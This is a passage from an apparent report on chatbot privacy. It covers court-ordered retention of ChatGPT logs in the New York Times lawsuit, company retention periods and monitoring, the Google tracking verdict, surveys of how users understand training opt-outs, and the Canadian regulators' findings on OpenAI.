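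One argument for deletion orders is that they can deter companies even if regulators rarely issue them. Suppose replacing a model would cost a company $500 million, and training on forbidden chats would earn it an extra $5 million. A 2% chance of a deletion order would cost the company $10 million on average, more than it would gain. A 2% chance of a $25 million fine would cost only $500,000 on average, so the company would still expect to profit. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a version of this argument by the lawyer Kyoungsic Min, who thinks deletion matters because it removes the asset a developer hopes to profit from. Min advises companies to record where each piece of training data came from, so that they can trace and remove it if a regulator asks. Fear of deletion would do some good if it led companies to keep such records, even if regulators never issued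 another order.

The calculation depends on the 2% chance. If outsiders discover only one violation in 100, and regulators order deletion in one in ten of those cases, the chance falls to 0.1% and the expected cost to $500,000, so deletion orders would deter very little. Companies also know that regulators would hesitate to destroy a popular product, so the threat is least believable against the companies with the most user chats.

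A deletion order would be more credible if it gave the company a year to retire every model trained on the data and forbade it to build later models on their weights or output. Everalbum's order came close, since "in whole or in part" could arguably cover a successor, but it allowed only 90 days. Chatbot companies replace their main models so often that a year's notice would cost them far less than immediate destruction, and the public would hardly notice. Such an order would still have closed the gap in the Alexa settlement, which set no date for retiring the models Amazon could keep.

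Some governments are moving towards allowing more training instead. In August 2026 South Korea's parliament passed a bill that gives companies a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). Where the law permits the training, a regulator can't order a model deleted for unlawful training, and users have to rely on whatever the company promised them.

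## The New York Times court order and what is stored after an opt-out

In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, whereas in the Everalbum and Alexa cases a regulator wanted companies to delete data they had kept too long. The order required OpenAI to store the chats as evidence and gave it no new permission to train on anything. It applied to users whether or not they had opted out of training.

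### The preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had infringed the newspaper's copyright by copying millions of articles, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to know, among other things, how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users. The evidence is in OpenAI's output logs (its records of conversations), some of which OpenAI was deleting, partly because users had asked it to.

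In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. But she asked whether the company could set deleted chats apart or anonymise them, and OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world in reply. By May it still hadn't committed to setting the chats aside, and the publishers had given the court figures suggesting there were a great many. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion.

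Within days OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider, and she refused. As Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, she thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate or whether the loss of deleted chats would bias the evidence. For example, if people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall are more likely than others to delete the conversation afterwards, the remaining chats would show less copying than took place.

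In a June filing to the district judge, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and forced the company to abandon its promise to let them control what it keeps.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who used the API without a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores nothing. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. If the tenant had deleted the conversation about mould on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July. Under the order, it had to move the conversation to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations.

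The duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved on 9 October. OpenAI could then resume erasing newly deleted chats, except those from accounts that an appendix to the agreement lists by domain. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, which it describes as limited user data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The data probably starts in April because OpenAI normally waits 30 days before erasing deleted chats, so chats deleted in late April would still have been on its servers when the order arrived in May. The company gave no date for erasing this data.

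The store may be incomplete. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had kept deleting logs after the order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Wang had already told OpenAI in February that there was an ongoing issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". OpenAI told people who deleted chats in the summer of 2025 that the order forced it to keep those chats, but its opponents say it didn't keep them all, so those people can't be sure whether a copy exists.

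### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to see chats that OpenAI had kept under its usual practices. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The publishers say they asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample was randomly drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

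OpenAI then proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered the company to produce all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

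OpenAI's best argument was about precedent. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, it warned that anyone who sued an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations without first narrowing the request to relevant ones. The company added that courts don't let people who sue Google read through millions of strangers' Gmail messages. A Times spokesperson replied that no user's privacy was at risk because the chats would be anonymised and under a protective order, which limits what the other side may do with evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) countered that people can often be re-identified from anonymised data.

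Stein found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, but according to News Plaintiffs, Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than the people in that case, because they had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations and OpenAI kept them "in the normal course of its business". On this reasoning, OpenAI's practice of storing chats helped its opponents get access to them.

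The irrelevant chats were also useful, because measuring how often ChatGPT copies articles requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't. OpenAI itself later relied on that total. In October 2026 it told the court that its expert had found 24 instances of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates. At OpenAI's rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copied passages. This rate covers the copying of news articles, not how often ChatGPT repeats one user's chats to another.

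Nothing in the published descriptions of the sample suggests that OpenAI left out users who had opted out of training. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts the number of conversations OpenAI keeps in the tens of billions. If OpenAI drew the sample from 20 billion conversations, it picked one in a thousand, and someone with 500 eligible chats had a 39% chance of having at least one included. The opposing lawyers would have received any included chats without the person's name, and the person would never have known.

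OpenAI removed much more than names. According to the publishers, the version it handed over on 15 December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, because OpenAI had run the text through an AI tool it had "augmented" for the purpose. Wang called the result "unusable", and in January OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, and to agree with the publishers on how to de-identify them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied books and articles, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. The publishers say OpenAI had assembled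 the larger collection by June 2023 for Giraffe, an internal project on how its models repeat copyrighted text, and had already removed personal details from it.

The news outlets' July motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chats originally selected because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error, and that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* reports that the company has described its limits on sharing logs as a way to protect users' privacy. As of early November 2026, the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI's training on the articles was lawful, the main question in the case, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government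 included, against New York Times*.

### Monitoring that an opt-out does not stop

A court order of this kind is unusual, but companies check chats for misuse every day. Opting out of training doesn't stop these checks at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

When a classifier flags a message, the system may block the answer or send the conversation to a person. Suppose the tenant types "I could kill him" after the landlord ignores a third letter. A classifier that looks for threats might well flag this. A reviewer who can read the rest of the conversation will see that the tenant is furious about a mouldy flat and close the case. If the conversation also contained the landlord's daily routine and a question about knives, the reviewer would worry. The reviewer needs more than the flagged sentence to tell these cases apart, and the rest of the stored conversation can either clear the tenant or incriminate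 them.

After a review, the company may warn the user or close the account, and closing an account can lead to longer storage. When someone deletes a ChatGPT account, OpenAI normally removes their phone number after 30 days so that they can register again, but it doesn't promise this for accounts it has disabled for breaking its rules. It presumably keeps those numbers to stop banned users from returning immediately.

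OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. At the time, it wasn't referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Police can also approach companies, and Google lists enforceable government requests among its reasons for processing Gemini chats.

A mistake in monitoring can harm one person far more than a mistake in training, because a single chat hardly changes the model. If a reviewer misreads the tenant's outburst, the tenant may lose their account or have to explain the remark to a police officer. Opting out of training doesn't stop reviewers from reading chats, even when someone opts out to keep strangers from reading about their life.

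### How long each company keeps chats

The retention periods below apply to personal accounts. OpenAI's and Google's come from their 2026 pages, and Anthropic's periods for flagged material come from the rules it published in 2025.

| Company | Type of data | How long the company may keep it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deleted chats | 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI | Temporary Chats | 30 days |
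| Google | Saved Gemini chats | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Google | Temporary chats, and chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours |
| Google | Chats that human reviewers have read, and feedback with the chats attached | 3 years |
| Anthropic | Deleted chats | 30 days |
| Anthropic | Chats flagged for breaking its rules | 2 years |
| Anthropic | The classifier's scores for flagged chats | 7 years |
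| Anthropic | Chats in which the user rated an answer | 5 years |

OpenAI's 30-day countdown to deletion starts when the user deletes a chat. Opting out of training doesn't start it, so someone who opted out in 2023 and never deletes anything may still have every conversation on OpenAI's servers. Opting out does shorten storage for Gemini and Claude users. A ChatGPT user who cares about storage has to delete old chats or use Temporary Chat, whether or not they have opted out of training.

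With Keep Activity off, someone who has one conversation a day has about three stored at any moment, compared with about 550 on Google's 18-month default. A breach or a court order would then expose a few days of their conversations instead of a year and a half.

Companies can keep some data much longer than the standard period. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off rates an answer, Google may keep the feedback and the attached chats for three years instead of 72 hours. Google also keeps some data longer for security, fraud prevention and legal reasons, and its Gemini notice gives no fixed limit. OpenAI also gives no maximum for data it keeps for security or legal reasons.

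Anthropic erases the text of a flagged chat after two years but may keep the classifier's score for another five. During those five years, the company could still see that the user had been flagged, but nobody could reread the chat to check whether the classifier was right. A leaked score reveals much less than a leaked transcript, so keeping only scores is often more private. But erasing the score along with the text would be fairer to people who were wrongly flagged.

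### Zero data retention

OpenAI normally logs the content developers send through its API and deletes it after 30 days. Some business customers can avoid almost all storage through a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never logs their prompts or answers. The 2025 order didn't affect these customers because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

Under zero retention, an AI company can still run a classifier on each request as it passes through, but it can't later compare that request with others. Zero retention also applies only to the AI company. Suppose a housing charity with a zero retention agreement uses OpenAI's API to run an advice service for tenants, and saves every transcript in its own database. OpenAI keeps nothing, but a court could order the charity to produce the transcripts.

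Anthropic no longer offers this option for its strongest models, because it began requiring 30 days of storage for them in June 2026. Enterprise customers can now keep Anthropic from holding their conversations only by storing the logs themselves.

OpenAI's description of its zero retention service dates from 2025, so a customer who wants zero retention with a newer model should check that model's terms. Ordinary consumers can't get zero retention from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The nearest substitute is a temporary chat.

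### Whether companies should store chats at all

The case for storage is strongest when each message looks harmless alone. Someone who wants help with a dangerous chemical process might spread twelve innocent-sounding questions evenly over four weeks. A detector with 72 hours of history would have only one or two of them to check at a time, but with 30 days it would have all twelve, and the pattern might be obvious. Storage also helps people the software has wrongly accused, as in the tenant's case, and lets a company examine an attack it discovers only afterwards.

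A company can't fully control what happens to user data once it has stored it. The 53 leaked images were in a research system, where OpenAI had put them for a purpose unrelated to sharing them. The publishers' lawsuit shows that stored data can also be used in ways that neither the company nor its users chose. In that case, a judge's order overrode the promise of deletion for more than four months.

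Companies also find new uses for stored chats. When people wrote to ChatGPT in early 2023, few probably expected OpenAI to gather 78 million conversations to study copyright problems, or later to choose ads based on past chats. Neither use is obviously harmful, and the copyright project may have helped stop ChatGPT from repeating other people's work. But both uses began after users had written the messages, and an opt-out from training doesn't cover either.

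Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, who argued that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data or keep it longer than it needs. This is partly unfair to OpenAI, since many users want to reopen a conversation from last year, which requires the company to store it. Kriger's point is stronger for chats that users have deleted and for copies they can't see.

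A lawsuit could also expose a person's chats much more directly than the Times case did. If the tenant sues the landlord, the landlord's lawyers can ask the tenant for any chats about the dispute, with the tenant's name still on them. US courts expect people to keep relevant evidence once they should foresee a lawsuit, so deleting the chats at that point could get the tenant into trouble. The publishers accused OpenAI of essentially the same thing. Deleting a chat months earlier, as a routine habit, would not raise the same problem.

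The main disagreement is therefore about how long companies need to keep chats to catch misuse. Google keeps opted-out Gemini chats for 72 hours, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep deleted chats for up to 30 days. Either Google misses slow-moving misuse that the others catch, or it relies on other data it keeps to prevent abuse, or 30 days is longer than necessary. None of the three companies publishes figures that would show which explanation is right, such as how many of the cases it acted on last year depended on messages more than three days old.

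Without those figures, a reasonable compromise would be to store everyone's chats briefly, keep longer only those that a human reviewer has confirmed as misuse, and hold both where research and advertising systems can't reach them. A court could still order the company to keep the stored chats for longer, but a company that erases unflagged chats after a few days would have much less to hand over if that happened.

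## The Google tracking verdict and what users think privacy switches do

In September 2025 a federal jury in California awarded $425.7 million to people whose app data Google had collected after they turned off a tracking setting. The case, Rodriguez v. Google, did not involve chatbots or AI training, but it is a rare one in which lawyers and jurors closely examined a privacy switch. The switch did less than users had believed. Many people also misunderstand the privacy switches in their chatbots.

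### What Google's setting did

Google accounts have a setting called Web & App Activity. An option under it covers activity in other companies' apps and websites that use Google's services. Many developers build Google's analytics software into their apps, and it sends Google a record of what people do there.

Google had told users since at least 2016 that it would stop collecting their data if they turned the supplemental option off, according to Dubin Research & Consulting's *Jury Awards $425.7 Million to Plaintiffs in California Trial Against Google* (2025). Dubin, a trial consultancy, published this to congratulate the plaintiffs' lawyers, so it reflects their reading of the wording. Someone who read it that way would have expected Google to stop learning when they opened, say, a fitness app. The plaintiffs said Google kept saving and using such information. Their lawyer told the jury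 that Google's own surveys and internal messages contained warnings that it was misleading users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*.

Google argued in its defence that the setting controlled only personalization. "When they turn off personalization, we honor that choice," a spokesperson said in a statement that MLex reported. On this view, turning the setting off stopped Google from using the data to tailor what a person saw, but Google still received the data. Google also argued that it kept the data separate from people's accounts.

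The jurors were split almost evenly when they began deliberating. They scrolled through Google's long privacy policy and accepted that users who agreed to it had let Google use their data to target ads. But they decided this permission didn't cover people who had then turned the setting off. After about ten hours, they found Google liable for invasion of privacy and for intrusion upon seclusion, which means deliberately prying into someone's private affairs (Top Class Actions, 2025).

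The class had 98 million members, so the award comes to about $4 each. The judge later granted the plaintiffs' lawyers $146.8 million in fees, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*, which would leave less than $3 each if the fees come out of the award. In September 2026, he refused to throw out the verdict. MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported three weeks later that Google had appealed, so the result could still change.

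The jurors' reasoning could matter for chatbots, because they gave more weight to a specific choice than to a general permission in a document few people read. ChatGPT's feedback exception also rests on a help page, and a jury that reasoned the same way might decide that the page doesn't count as consent from someone who had turned the training switch off. Someone who thinks the switch also stops OpenAI from storing chats would have a weaker case, since its label mentions only improving the model. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, though, and it is under appeal.

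### Who knows about the opt-out, and who uses it

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and surveyed 906 of them who used a chatbot at least once a week. More than half (53.8%) didn't know companies could use their chats to improve models, and another 10.5% believed companies didn't do this. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out, while 76.5% weren't sure whether they could.

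Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. They left privacy out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about it. Of the respondents, 28.9% knew about the opt-out and 7.1% (15 people) had used it. Most of those who knew about it had not used it, so lack of awareness explains only part of the low use.

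The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, and it may differ outside Britain. The survey still provides the missing opt-out rate needed to interpret the 53 leaked images. If the switch did nothing, the chance of finding no opted-out users among them would be about 2% at an opt-out rate of 7%, and about 11% at a rate of 4%. If OpenAI's statement that there were none is true, it is fairly good evidence that the switch worked.

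The two British surveys differ on whether people know about training. In Grosse and Ebert's, 35.8% knew that companies could train on their data, while in Malki and colleagues', 75.8% had already heard that companies might train on chats. Both surveys recruited through the same online platform, and about 70% of each sample had a degree, so the difference probably comes mainly from the questions. People can more easily say they have heard of a scenario than that they knew it applied to them. Malki and colleagues suspect that many participants took "training" to mean improving an app generally and didn't picture a model that might retain their words.

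Users' understanding doesn't appear to have improved much since then. In August 2026 the search company DuckDuckGo published *Survey*, a study of what AI users know. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits when people worry about chatbots. According to CyberInsider, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that companies might train on their conversations. The pollsters also asked about six practices, including human review and the use of chats in lawsuits, and 43% knew of none.

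In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States, recruited largely through social media. Participants tended to disagree that they read chatbots' privacy policies (an average of 2.38 on a five-point scale). About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. That is far more than the 7.1% of Malki and colleagues' participants who had opted out, but it is much easier to state an intention than to find a setting, and people who review their settings don't always change them.

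### The 76% figure

Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* cites a much gloomier statistic that has circulated among privacy professionals. In a UK study, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. That study, *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* by Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024), had a final sample of 41 people, mostly students and staff recruited around a computer science department in London.

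The figure appears in the paper's abstract but not in its results. It seems to combine the 32% who took no steps to protect their privacy when using chatbots with the 44% who took only a few. If so, it measures what people did, not what they understood. The researchers asked about three risks: revealing identifying details, being recognised by one's writing style, and having one's personality profiled. Of the participants, 71% were aware of at least two, and only 5% were aware of none.

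The experiment in the same paper is more useful. Participants answered ten questions about one subject, such as their pet or morning routine, in an online form, and ten about a different subject in conversation with a chatbot. The researchers gave each answer one point if it contained only what the question asked for and two if the person volunteered more. Although the questions were similar, people told the chatbot more, with an average total of 15 points compared with 12 for the form. The sample is small, and the researchers had promised participants anonymity, which probably made them more open in both tasks.

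Consumer Reports (2024), an American consumer organisation, used much larger samples. The research institute NORC surveyed 2,062 US adults for it in August 2023, and Consumer Reports surveyed another 2,070 that November. Christakis reports that 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and only 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising. Because these answers record what people want rather than what they think companies do, they can't show how many users misunderstand a setting. They do show that an opt-out limited to training doesn't address storage, which many people care about, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all store chats for at least a short time afterwards.

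### Misunderstandings in both directions

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), which reports interviews with 19 ChatGPT users, helps explain why people misread the settings. Some interviewees thought the chatbot worked like a search engine. Someone who believes this would expect their questions to leave nothing behind in the model, and so would have no reason to look for a training switch. Fourteen of the 19 did not know about the privacy controls that ChatGPT had at the time.

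Malki and colleagues showed participants an invented settings screen with an option called "Chat history and training" and asked for the most likely effect of turning it off. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that future training would leave out their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. The researchers also asked participants what would happen after they deleted a chat, and when.

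| What some users believe | How many, in the survey by Malki and colleagues | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out also removes what a model has already learned | 36% | It affects only later training |
| Deleting all chats removes what a model learned from them, now or eventually | 53% | Existing models stay as they are |
| Opting out has no effect on training | 10% | Companies promise to leave new chats out, with exceptions |
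| A skilled user could make a chatbot reveal other people's chats | 68% thought it possible | It is possible in principle, but very unlikely for a detail that appears once |

Some of the answers about opting out must have been guesses. If the 10% who chose "no effect" were all guessing, and guessers split evenly among the three options, about 30% of participants guessed. In that case, about 26% really believed that opting out erases the past, and about 44% knew the right answer.

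People who expect too much protection may share things they would otherwise hold back. The tenant from the earlier example might opt out and then type a furious message about the landlord, thinking that nobody at the company can read it, when a reviewer still can. The survey had no question about whether opting out stops storage or human review, so we don't know how many people believe it does. But only 40% of participants had previously heard that a company's staff might read chats. About three in four also expected deleted chats to be erased permanently right away, although OpenAI and Anthropic may take up to 30 days. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 25% knew that courts or police could demand chat records.

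The opposite mistake is to think that any chat might appear in a stranger's answer. In Malki and colleagues' study, 68% of participants thought that a skilled user could extract other people's chats, but 42% rated their concern about this at one of the top two points on a five-point scale. Researchers have extracted training data from chatbots, so the fear has some basis, but it is out of proportion for most conversations. It could lead the tenant to leave out the child's asthma when asking which mould cleaner is safe.

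People who think opting out is pointless may leave training on, just as people who don't know about the setting do. One of Malki and colleagues' participants said that even people who don't use the app are "hoovered up as a data point". This is partly true, but it is a poor reason to leave the switch on, because the switch still controls whether the company may train on new chats. Another participant expected no protection except "safety in numbers". That fits the evidence well for one person's influence on how a model behaves, but less well for a phone number that the person has typed in fifty letters.

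Participants worried least about training on a user's chats, which is what the switch controls. Only 9% rated it in the top two points of the concern scale, compared with 63% for a cyberattack that leaks chats along with names and email addresses. Most people are probably right to rank them this way, though few would guess from the word "training" that opting out can also help protect against leaks.

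### Shared chats in Google's results

In the summer of 2025, people's private ChatGPT conversations became public through a sharing feature, not because a model revealed them. Users could share a conversation by creating a web page that anyone with the link could open. When doing so, they could tick a box labelled "make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller text that this "allows it to be shown in web searches", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to Fresh Privacy Concerns, Removes Feature*.

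Search engines then listed the pages. Anyone could browse strangers' conversations by searching Google for the part of the address that all shared links had in common. The magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 conversations, The Washington Times (2025) reported, and CPO Magazine described a figure of about that size as only the initial count. The pages weren't linked to user accounts, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have removed identifying details that people had typed into the chats.

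Suppose the tenant had ticked the box, thinking it would help a sister find the mould conversation. The landlord could then have found it by searching for the building's address. The tenant's training setting would have made no difference, because the text came from a web page, not a model's weights. Someone who discovered their chat this way could easily have concluded that ChatGPT had learned it and was repeating it to strangers.

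OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" that had given people too many chances to share things by accident. King and colleagues found that Amazon's chatbot, Nova, also let search engines list shared chats, with the user's name removed, and Grok's public links exposed far more conversations than were initially counted for ChatGPT.

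Nobody knows how many of the people who ticked ChatGPT's box meant to publish their chats. The box was optional, and OpenAI had explained what it did in one short line. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, argues that the episode shows how hard privacy settings are to design. The episode is also evidence against the popular remedy of replacing a long policy with a short explanation on the screen where people make the choice.

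### What happens when the default changes

Defaults seem to affect people's choices more than explanations do. The major chatbots trained on chats unless users objected, and in the British survey 7% had opted out. When Everalbum made users decide about face recognition, about a quarter of those who answered turned it off. At Cursor, which turned Privacy Mode on for every member of a team, more than half of users had it on.

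These figures fit the idea that people mostly keep whatever setting a company has chosen for them, but they can't prove it. Face recognition may bother people more than training does, and Cursor's users are programmers, many of whom work on confidential code. An experiment could test the idea by randomly showing each user a screen with training already on, a screen with training already off, or a screen with two equal buttons. Anthropic could have run this experiment in 2025, when it asked all its existing consumer users to choose. If, for example, 10% of users refused training with the toggle preset to on and 60% refused with equal buttons, much of the agreement Anthropic recorded would have come from the design of the screen.

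The effort of opting out can have a similar effect. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* reports interviews done when ChatGPT's switch still took away users' chat history, and the form that let them keep it was behind a link in a help article. One participant assumed that a form so hard to find would also be complicated to fill in. The paper calls these features dark patterns, designs that steer people away from a choice they might otherwise make. Several interviewees also expected to opt out one conversation at a time, which ChatGPT users can now approximate with a Temporary Chat.

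People who opt out may also differ from other users. Malki and colleagues found that participants were more likely to have opted out if they used chatbots for work or used several of them. The study had only 15 opt-outs to analyse, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. If they hold, a company that trains on the remaining chats will get less data from people who use chatbots in their jobs.

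### Whose job it is to close the gap

After the verdict, the foreperson of the Google jury said, "The average user is probably not a reader." American privacy law mostly assumes that users do read. Companies publish what they do with data, and consumers who keep using the service count as having agreed. King and colleagues cite research finding that reading the privacy policies a person encounters would take hundreds of hours. Malki and colleagues cite a British study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked through to a privacy policy.

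There is still a case for holding users responsible. Companies explain the main facts about training on their help pages. More than half of Malki and colleagues' participants correctly predicted what an opt-out does, and most of those who knew about the setting chose not to use it. Nearly three-quarters said that training on users' chats concerned them only slightly or not at all. People who don't mind contributing to a model have little reason to read about how to stop.

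That argument works for the basic choice about training but not for the exceptions. A user who has found the switch and turned it off can't reasonably be expected to guess that a thumbs up on a recipe partly reverses it. The company also knows much more than any one user about how people misread its settings. It can survey a thousand users about what they think a switch does, and reword the label until most of them answer correctly. If the plaintiffs' lawyer in the Google case was right, Google already had survey results of that kind and left users with the wrong impression.

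Chatbots also encourage people to confide in them, which makes mistakes about privacy more harmful. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and describes a stark gap between these users' concerns and what they do. In DuckDuckGo's survey, a third of users said they told chatbots things they kept from other people. A company that designs its chatbot to sound like a sympathetic listener has some responsibility for what people tell it.

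Christakis praises Google for bluntly warning Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but thinks warnings aren't enough while the product keeps inviting people to share. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. Companies wouldn't use these conversations for ads or train on them, except for narrow safety purposes defined in advance. They would delete the conversations quickly, keep any personalisation separate from the rest of the chatbot, and let staff read them only in exceptional cases that auditors could check.

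This would protect people without requiring them to understand several settings, but its name might mislead them. Some users would take "sealed" to mean that no one could ever read the chat, when a safety reviewer or a court still might. Users would also have to recognise that a conversation belonged there. The tenant, who came for help with a letter about mould, might not think of it as a health conversation until they had already mentioned the child's asthma in an ordinary chat.

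## The Canadian investigation of OpenAI and who can check an opt-out

Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated ChatGPT for three years and published joint findings on 6 May 2026. They were in a better position than ordinary users to find out what a training switch does, but they still had to rely on OpenAI's account of most of what happens to a chat after a user types it.

### How the regulators investigated

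The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the federal regulator, began investigating a complaint in April 2023 that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. A month later it opened a joint investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. They examined only the versions of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI's lawyers sent the investigators long written answers, including results of the company's own tests. The investigators interviewed several OpenAI employees in San Francisco, Canada and online. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they also used ChatGPT as ordinary customers would, creating accounts, reading the notices and exporting their data. They used press reports and research papers only for context.

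The Canadian regulators asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but the company refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The regulators therefore never inspected the training data or the software that is supposed to keep opted-out chats out of it.

This makes some of the investigators' conclusions more reliable than others. When they found against OpenAI, they could often rely on its own admissions, such as that it trains on personal information, which it had little reason to invent. When they found in its favour, they mostly relied on its assurances. For example, OpenAI told them that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 98% and 100% effective, respectively, at withholding private information, but they noted that it offered nothing to corroborate this. They also accepted, without seeing the data, that OpenAI had trained on only a small subset of chats.

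### What they found about chats

All four regulators accepted that training on some chats was a legitimate way to improve ChatGPT. They disagreed about consent, and Quebec's regulator went further than the others on the training switch.

| Question | Federal regulator | British Columbia and Alberta | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did users validly consent to training on their chats? | Not for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; acceptable now, on conditions | Not for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; no finding on later changes | Yes for people with accounts or the app; no for signed-out users on the web |
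| May training be on by default? | No separate finding | No separate finding | No, since September 2023 |
| Did OpenAI handle storage properly? | Not at first; acceptable now, on conditions | No | No, even after its changes |

OpenAI argued that people consented by choosing to type personal information into ChatGPT after seeing a notice. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators replied that chats can contain sensitive details and that early users had no reason to expect their chats to be used for training, so OpenAI should have asked for express consent. OpenAI showed the notice only once. People using ChatGPT without an account saw it after they had sent their first message and received an answer.

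The federal regulator then accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent from now on, partly because people know more about AI than they did in 2022 and partly because OpenAI has a better tool for masking personal information. The first reason is weak because many regular users in the British surveys didn't know about training or the opt-out. The second depends on OpenAI's own tests of its tool.

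OpenAI told the regulators that by October 2023 only a "negligible" number of Canadian users had opted out. The regulators warned against reading this as support for training, because many people didn't know about the practice and, until April 2024, anyone who used the switch to opt out also lost their chat history. The regulators called this a deceptive design. Some signed-out users couldn't opt out in their settings because the option was missing from ChatGPT's mobile website for a time. OpenAI fixed this on 4 November 2025 and didn't describe the omission as deliberate, so it was presumably a mistake.

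The 53 leaked images are also weaker evidence if the opt-out rate was "negligible". But the rate has probably risen since 2023, and the British survey, which is more recent, put it at 7%.

### Quebec's objection to the default

Since September 2023, Quebec law has required technology services with privacy settings to default to the most protective ones. ChatGPT's training setting is on by default.

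OpenAI argued that the law concerned who could see information, whereas the switch controlled how the company used information internally. It also argued that users had taken a positive step by clicking "Continue" when they signed up. Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, rejected both arguments. It reasoned that accepting the terms only lets a person choose whether to use ChatGPT, while the law gives them a separate choice about each privacy setting. It added that training isn't purely internal, since what a model learned can sometimes appear in its responses to other users.

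Of the findings, this one has the broadest implications for opt-outs. By the Quebec regulator's reasoning, training should be off by default, and a company would have to persuade people to turn it on. The evidence on defaults suggests that far fewer people would then be in the training data.

### How long training copies last

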